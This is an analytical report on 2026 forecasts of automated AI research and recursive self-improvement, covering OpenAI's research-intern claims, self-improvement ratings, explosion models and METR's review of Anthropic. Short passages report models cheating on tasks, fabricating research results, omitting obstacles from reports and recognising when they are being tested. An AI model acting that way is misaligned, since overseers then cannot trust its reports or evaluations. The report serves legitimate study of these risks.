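In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. This is five years after the latest date in Sutskever's range and more than 20 years after the dates Hassabis gave in October. Part of the difference comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires an AI to beat top professionals at a limited cost. The definition leaves out physical work, so LeCun's point about missing robots can't explain the gap.

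The panel has tended to underestimate progress, and so have other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too slow, as were Todd's own. Company leaders' forecasts were mostly a little too fast. According to Todd, someone who heard "six months" from a company leader and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's forecast for code roughly fits this rule, since he predicted 90% within three to six months and Anthropic came close after 14.

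If the same rule held over longer periods, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. If progress runs twice as fast as the panel assumes, its median forecast moves from 2050 to about 2038. These corrections bring the two forecasts much closer together, but they may not apply to AGI. A forecaster can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that AI won't be able to do the hardest professional work for decades.

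## OpenAI's target dates for an automated AI researcher

On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has since said it met the first goal. Meeting the second would change AI research much more, because an intern still needs people to decide what to work on and what the results mean.

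### What OpenAI promised

Altman summarized the plan in a post the next day, which Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. He called the dates "internal goals" and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", but thought the public should know about it because its possible effects were so large.

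Altman and Pachocki didn't always describe the dates as goals. On the livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have the intern by September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information understood Pachocki to be making a "very specific prediction" that OpenAI expected to have both systems on time. A company can set a goal it has a one-in-five chance of meeting, but saying it "expects" to meet the goal suggests a chance of more than half. Neither man gave a probability, so the dates are best read as targets.

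OpenAI can also make itself more likely to meet its own target. It can put more people and computing power into the project, and *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the company had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. It can also choose an easy definition of success, and its definitions in October 2025 were loose. Pachocki described the 2028 system as one that could deliver large research projects autonomously (ARY News, *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*). He added that it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*).

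### How OpenAI graded the intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as an AI that works under people's direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

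Most of the measurements show how much researchers use agents. The median researcher used them modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a year for the median researcher and at least $1.75 million for a heavy user. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but Mark Chen of OpenAI told The Information that the company's researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, its coding agent, as OpenAI spends on hiring them.

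Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also doesn't show that agents did three quarters of the research, because their hours count whether or not they succeed. A researcher can reach the average by leaving four agents running for about six hours each.

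Other figures are a little more informative about whether the agents are useful. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. Attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues fix failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The drop in attendance is good evidence that the agents are useful, because researchers would have kept coming if the agents' advice hadn't worked.

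The most relevant measurement is how often agents succeed at researchers' requests. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the requests by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. In October, the rate for requests in the four-to-eight-hour group was 35%.

In the six months before the September announcement, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If that was still true in October, agents completed fewer than 18% of tasks of that length without help.

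Those tasks take at most one working day, while the definition of an intern mentions tasks of a few days. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's October success rates, gives a success rate of about 17% on three-day tasks, including the ones where people helped. This estimate is rough because three days is well outside the range of the data. A 17% success rate would still satisfy the definition, which requires only that the system "can" do such tasks under human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

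OpenAI's claim holds up better in a comparison with human interns, who also need help and often fail. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He may well be right, since an agent answers immediately and he can run several at once. OpenAI's claim is therefore reasonable by its own definition, but that definition is less demanding than many people would have expected in October 2025.

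No outside evaluator has published a check of these measurements. Outsiders don't know how often the classifier agrees with the researchers who made the requests, whether its estimates of human time are right, or how much of the agents' work contributed to a better model. An evaluator could test the first fairly easily by picking 200 sessions at random and asking the researchers whether they got what they needed. If the success rate were 35%, the sample's estimate would usually be within seven percentage points of it.

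### What a researcher has to do that an intern doesn't

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that would come up with its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI's agents do very little of this now. The company sorted their output using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the text the agents produced.

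That share probably understates how much planning agents do, because a decision that redirects a month of work can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Pachocki expects people to keep some of this role. Heaven reports that Pachocki envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", in which AI systems work coherently for as long as a project needs while people stay in charge and set the goals. For example, people might ask for a cheaper way to train models, and the system would choose which ideas to test.

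Such a project could last months, and a researcher has to remember why an approach failed weeks earlier, whereas an intern can forget a task after finishing it. Agents would also need to get much better at noticing their early mistakes.

Judging ambiguous results may be the hardest part. Suppose a change to the training method makes a small model 0.3% more accurate. The improvement may be luck or may disappear in a larger model, and finding out could cost millions of dollars in computing power. When the researcher decides whether to pursue the change, no program can check whether that decision is right.

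Running more experiments doesn't remove the problem. If 5 out of 100 new ideas work, and a quick experiment passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, it will pass four good ideas and about five bad ones. Agents that run ten times as many experiments will produce 40 real improvements and nearly 50 false ones, and someone will have to tell them apart. OpenAI's success rates don't measure this skill, because the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

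A system that judges results also has to report them honestly. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. A supervisor who checks an intern's work every afternoon will catch some of these omissions, but if nobody checks for two months, an early one could ruin the whole project.

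### GPT-6.2 Astra's rating for self-improvement

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time the company had given that rating to a model it was releasing. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chats, released on 23 November, also reached High, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. In June, none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*.

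OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the two levels. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of that. One is an agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is several months in which each generational improvement in its models, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

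A model rated High assists people who direct the work, so it is much closer to the intern than to the researcher. OpenAI's rating supports its claim to have met the first goal, because a mid-career engineer is more useful than an intern, but it doesn't show that the second goal is close.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests OpenAI used:

- finding out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
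- writing a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improving a trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power
- building a model from competition data and predicting examples it hasn't seen

He calls the result on training a small language model a "huge jump", and thinks the tests are adequate if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. But each test gives the model a goal and a way to score the result, and none requires it to choose a question or decide whether an unclear result is worth another month of work. The tests also measure what the model can do rather than how much it helps researchers, which is how High is defined.

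The gap between the two models also looks small. GPT-6.2 Astra is only slightly ahead of Sol on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on one coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. Astra has probably crossed the High threshold by a small margin.

OpenAI had a reason not to give this rating lightly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High to have adequate safeguards before release, which adds work and expense. The rating could also impress investors who want to see AI speeding up research, but if OpenAI had been trying to impress them, it would probably have given Sol the same rating.

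Reaching Critical would have much larger consequences, because OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Success in March 2028 could therefore trigger the halt if the automated researcher was better than human scientists. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody could measure the slower of the two signs, since OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational" improvement or "several months". It proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months (about 334 working hours). Starting from the 16 hours METR measured in March 2026, the horizon would pass two months in late summer 2027 if it doubled every four months and in autumn 2028 if it doubled every seven, which puts OpenAI's target date between the two.

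### Pachocki's warning and Altman's superintelligence dates

On the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said superintelligence might be less than a decade away. By September 2026 he was more worried about how fast AI was moving. He published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, the same weekend OpenAI declared the intern goal met. According to Kahn, he warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers, hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. He wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed" and that the results often surprise the people who grow it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

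OpenAI's chief scientist set a date for an automated researcher and then asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI reconciles the two by saying that the system would work under human supervision and could also do safety research. The company distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement at full speed, which it says it may not want to pursue and doesn't yet know how to make safe. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain, because a system that can run a three-month project with little help could also run the next one, and a company in a race would be tempted to let it.

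Tom's Hardware found the timing of Pachocki's warning "a little suspect", because cheaper rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. But that explains the warning poorly, since telling customers that nobody fully understands a new model is unlikely to help OpenAI defend its price.

Altman's broader forecasts, about when superintelligence might arrive, moved at least two years closer in 17 months. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from September 2024, he wrote that it might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, or about early 2028. Both statements were about what might happen, so neither can be read as a median forecast.

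The 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's target. It puts early superintelligence at about the same time as the automated researcher, although a superintelligence should be able to do everything the researcher can and much more. Both dates could be right if one system led to the other within months, or if "early versions" means superhuman at only some kinds of work. Altman's remark that OpenAI might have an AGI-level system by the end of 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the target. Under the OpenAI charter's definition, an AGI can still be worse than people at some kinds of work, but for both dates to be right, AI research would have to be one of them for another 15 months.

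### What to look for in 2027

OpenAI's success rates give a rough indication of whether it is on course. From March to October 2026, the length of task that its agents completed in half of their attempts doubled about every five months and reached 2.2 hours. If an automated researcher has to succeed at half of its three-month projects, that task length must reach about 500 working hours. It would have to double every 2.2 months to get there by March 2028.

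| Date | 50% horizon at the 2026 pace | 50% horizon needed for three-month projects by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| June 2027 | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| December 2027 | 15 hours | 190 hours |
| March 2028 | 23 hours | 500 hours |

By June 2027 the two paths will differ by a factor of four, enough to tell them apart despite the noise in OpenAI's data. If agents then finish half of the tasks that take a person three or four days, the target will look achievable. If they finish half of the tasks that take a person one day, OpenAI will probably miss it, unless agents suddenly improve or people divide the projects into much smaller pieces.

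A lab of many agents could plausibly split a three-month project into a few hundred short tasks, check each one and redo the ones that failed, so no single agent would need a 500-hour horizon. But an agent or person would still have to plan the tasks and notice when the plan was wrong. The share of successful tasks that need human help would be a good second sign. If it is still above half at the end of 2027, people will still be doing much of the supervision that the 2028 system is supposed to make unnecessary.

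The most convincing evidence would be OpenAI training a flagship model using a research idea that an agent had proposed, tested and defended. One such idea could be luck, but ten in a year would suggest some research taste. OpenAI would have to record who had each idea at the time, since people tend to remember successful ideas as their own.

Outside tests may be less informative than they used to be. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimates of its 50% time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and METR considered none of them robust. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested, so evaluators may find it harder to tell whether its scores reflect how it behaves outside tests.

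OpenAI could still declare success with a weaker system. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of autonomous work on large projects, but in September 2026 the company described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". Supervision can mean anything from checking a temp's work every hour to guiding a doctoral student over several years, so the phrase could describe almost any level of autonomy. If OpenAI published a definition in 2027 with a minimum project length, a success rate and a limit on human help, outsiders could judge in 2028 whether its system met that definition.

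A missed date would also be hard to interpret if OpenAI had chosen to slow down. It paused some training in 2026, and it acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". If safety pauses total six months before March 2028, an automated researcher that arrives in September 2028 will have taken about as much working time as OpenAI planned.

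## Whether AI will soon build its own successors

OpenAI's automated researcher would still work under human supervision. Some researchers expect that within a few years AI will build the next generation of models with no people involved. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not happened and was "not inevitable".

The forecasts involve two questions that are easy to confuse: whether AI will be able to do all the research that goes into a new model, and whether progress would then keep getting faster. AI could do all this research and still improve models no faster than human teams do now.

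### Clark's 60% by the end of 2028

In his personal newsletter in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the most precise forecast. He gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He put the chance by the end of 2027 at 30% and didn't expect it in 2026. If the probability rises evenly during 2028, it reaches 50% around the start of September.

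If 2027 passes without such a model and he learns nothing else, his numbers imply a 43% chance for 2028 (30 / 70). He therefore thinks the yearly chance is rising, which fits his remark to Axios that progress will, if anything, speed up. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he says he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

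Clark argues that most AI research is unglamorous. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, find out what breaks and fix it. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, but he thinks a model could improve its successors without such ideas, though more slowly. He cites tests of this routine work. On CORE-Bench, an AI must reproduce a paper's results using the paper's code. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

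PostTrainBench is more informative because it compares agents with professional AI researchers. In this small version of the real job, an agent receives a small model that has learned from text but has had no further training, and tries to improve the model's scores on a set of tests. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28% in April, about half the 51% scored by the versions that the companies' own researchers had made.

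Clark doesn't expect success in 2027 because he thinks research needs some creativity, and AI has shown little of it. One team of mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one of them mildly interesting.

It may be hard to tell whether Clark's forecast has come true, because he is predicting what a model will be able to do, and a company may not want to risk its largest training run to test this. He expects someone to demonstrate the ability first with a smaller, cheaper model, within a year or two. A model that trains a new version using its makers' existing methods would arguably satisfy the forecast, but a successor that was better because of the model's own ideas would be far more important.

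Other forecasters have given looser dates. *'Ultimate risk'* (Booth, 2025), in *The Guardian*, reported Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, which he called the "ultimate risk". This is a deadline for a decision, but it implies that AI might be able to train itself by then. One reason to worry, given in Clark's essay, is that small errors accumulate. If a method of keeping a model's aims right is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it will be 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Companies now produce only a few generations a year, so this would become urgent only if AI greatly shortened the time between them.

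Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026, thought AGI could arrive by 2029 but would need to learn continuously (The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*). He has since founded Core Automation, which aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world" and plans to start by automating its own research (The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). The company is already looking for new learning algorithms and an alternative to the transformer, the sort of inventions that Clark thinks people will need only if current methods fail.

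### What researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were at universities, and the other five worked at large technology firms, a start-up and nonprofits. The study does not name the participants, who included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories.

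Seventeen participants described roughly the same three stages. AI first speeds up researchers, who still direct and check the work. It then does whole parts of a project while people choose the direction. Finally, it carries out complete research cycles by itself. By this description, the leading companies were somewhere in the second stage in late 2026, though their agents often failed at the parts they were given.

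Most participants at AI companies saw a clear path through the last stage that needed only steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that progress would become explosive. One company researcher said people wrongly talk as if self-improvement will suddenly start one day, when it is already happening gradually.

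Both groups may be biased. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one objection after another, but sceptics replied that these companies have investors to impress. A PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Some participants noted that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies.

Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the study is much better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those with strong views were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

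One company researcher predicted that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 40 hours in spring 2027, assuming that it would double every four months and guessing that it needed five more doublings. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours in November 2026 suggests that models are reaching that length several months early.

Of the 20 participants who took a clear position on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for keeping them internal were that a release would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. OpenAI, however, has released the first model it rated High for self-improvement.

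### How the loop would work

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The researchers argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say this could cause an "intelligence explosion", meaning that years of progress happen in months or less.

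The loop has five steps:

1. AI becomes as good at research as human experts and costs about as much to run as today's models.
2. A company runs a huge number of copies.
3. The copies find better training methods, data and code.
4. With this better software, the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model.
5. The larger or more capable workforce finds the next improvements sooner.

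Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce in step 2. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands that a leading company employs.

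The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as when engineers used computers to design better chips. But people did most of that work, so faster computers sped up only part of it.

The paper says some "tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. It bases this date on METR's time horizon, which it describes as doubling about every three months since 2024. Slower growth would also be enough. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a horizon that doubled every five and a half months would reach about 500 hours, or three months of work, by June 2028.

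OpenAI's data on its own research suggest a much later date. If its agents keep improving at their 2026 pace, in June 2028 they will complete half of the tasks that take a person about 35 hours, less than a working week. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks may not make real work faster, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can do. Their date is plausible for AI's performance in tests but looks early for its work inside a company.

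### When research speeds itself up

Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects in a model that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, for example how efficiently it uses computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, so that doubling the effort multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ. β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. A fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year if β is zero, and by a shrinking percentage if β is positive.

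While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the first equation and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β. Progress speeds up when r is greater than 1, because this growth rate then rises as the software improves, and slows down when r is less than 1.

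Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three branches of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They assume the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, as it does now. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

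If r is instead 0.73, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's 90% range for one of the branches, and β stays at 1.01, then λ is 0.74 and each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software quality | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 20 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 8 years |
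| Speed of progress afterwards (today = 1) | 11 | 0.2 |

In the first case, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks by the end of the 17 months. In the second, progress would slow to a fifth of its present speed even though AI would do all the research.

The data are insufficient to show which case is right. The 90% ranges for two of the three branches extend below 1. Companies were also adding computing power quickly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower than estimated. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which could make it higher.

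The 17-month figure also depends on how fast software is improving now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the first doubling took nine months, the nine doublings would take almost three years. However, this measure tracks only one old, easy target, so it probably misses many recent gains.

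Both columns of the table assume that progress starts at today's pace. But replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers could cause a sudden jump at the start, even if r were below 1 and the pace later fell. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model of the loop and reaches a similar conclusion, that progress can be rapid without self-amplification and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. One very fast year therefore wouldn't show which column applied.

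### What could slow the loop down

The equations leave out computing power for experiments. Suppose a company can test an idea properly only with an experiment one thousandth the size of its largest training run. If software becomes twice as efficient, each chip does twice as much useful work, but the largest training run also becomes effectively twice as big. The experiments then have to be twice as big too, so the company can run no more of them than before. After nine doublings, it would have 512 times as many AI researchers sharing the same number of experiments.

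According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion like this. If small experiments remain good guides to large models, the company can instead run twice as many after each doubling. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some methods, such as the transformer, bring big gains only with a lot of training compute. So nobody knows how much the need for larger experiments would slow progress.

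Some results also take a long time, because a leading company's main training run can last three months or more. In the fast case above, the third doubling takes about two and a half months, so software would have to improve that much before a company could train a new model from scratch. Companies could get around this for a while by training an existing model further or making it cheaper to run. But if some flaws appear only in a full-size model, the work would still have to wait for one to be trained, no matter how many researchers there were.

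Research taste, or skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, could be a harder limit. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two other participants thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Anthropic also considers research taste still among the hardest parts of the job for AI, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

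Even a small remaining role for people would limit how much AI could speed up research. If choosing and judging ideas takes a tenth of the time in a research project and only people can do it, AI could make research at most ten times as fast, even if it did everything else instantly. The explosion in the first column would then stop before the ninth doubling.

AI's weak research taste may be becoming less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Clark's argument also suggests that taste matters less when an AI can try many variations of an existing method. That works for choosing the settings of a training run, which a company can test with little computing power. It works much less well for ideas that show their value only at full scale, so weak taste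 would make the shortage of computing power worse.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers at METR and several universities, ask whether AI has already made progress self-sustaining. They mean that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. The answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration when:

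(direct effect) + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of software on AI ability) > 1

All three effects are elasticities. The direct effect measures how existing software changes the rate at which researchers find further improvements, and it is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product in the second bracket is the loop. In the model with full automation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop is λ, so the condition becomes r > 1.

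The loop is weaker while people still do much of the research. In a simple version, AI contributes a share s of the research effort and people contribute the rest, so that E = H^(1−s) × A^s, where H is the fixed amount of human work. The condition becomes s × r > 1. With r = 1.39, AI would have to contribute at least 72% of the effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. With r = 0.73, even 100% wouldn't be enough.

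Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from usage data, measuring AI ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, research would become about four times as productive at 15% per point, but only about 2.4 times at 9% (1.15^10 and 1.09^10).

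By this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at more than twice Ryan Greenblatt's estimate. If engineers elsewhere exaggerate as much, AI progress is further from the threshold than the 9% implies.

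The loop could also be strong but narrow, in that AI might get much better at making AI software efficient without getting much better at other valuable work. Efficiency gains would then accelerate with little effect on the economy, which is close to what Nathan Lambert expects. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman at subjects like mathematics long before it is superhuman at most things.

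Outsiders lack the data to make better estimates. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring such reports.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more than most companies about AI building its own successors. Its June report, *When AI builds itself*, found that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). At other companies, output has risen much less than the amount of code written, so Anthropic's research probably hasn't become eight times as fast.

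Anthropic's automation index, introduced in September, comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. This lets the company rate far more work than people could read, but a model that misses a mistake when doing research may also miss it when judging who led the project. Anthropic could check this by asking researchers to rate a random sample of their own projects without seeing the model's ratings.

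A rising share for Claude also doesn't have to mean that people lead less work. If Anthropic's staff still lead 100 projects and Claude completes 35 small extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is 26%. If Claude has instead taken over 26% of the work people used to do, they can spend that time on the rest and get through about 35% more of it (1 / 0.74). This gain is much smaller than the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, so much of the speed-up probably comes from work that people still lead with Claude's help.

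The index rose by an average of five percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 100% in November 2027, in time for Clark's 2027 date, to which he gives a 30% chance. But companies hand over the easiest work first, and the last work to be handed over would include choosing what to research and deciding whether an unclear result is real. In September, Google DeepMind's staff were still handing only about 12% of their code changes entirely to agents. Clark's 30% for 2027 therefore looks too high. His 60% for 2028 is harder to dismiss because it gives AI another year to improve at judging research, but AI would have to improve at this faster than anyone has yet measured.

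Clark's forecast also has less independent support than it seems to. *When AI builds itself* and the paper by Chan and colleagues agree with his essay, but he helped write both of them. Cunningham and colleagues, who provide a more independent check, found that the loop was getting stronger but could not yet sustain itself.

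## What outside investigators found inside Anthropic in 2026

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research use public data or figures that companies choose to publish. In 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined Anthropic's internal records and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the extra speed.

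### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. According to Mowshowitz, the data they saw included test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

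Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. It could also redact anything non-public from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence.

### How one measures a change of pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines many tests into one scale, because any single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

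S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

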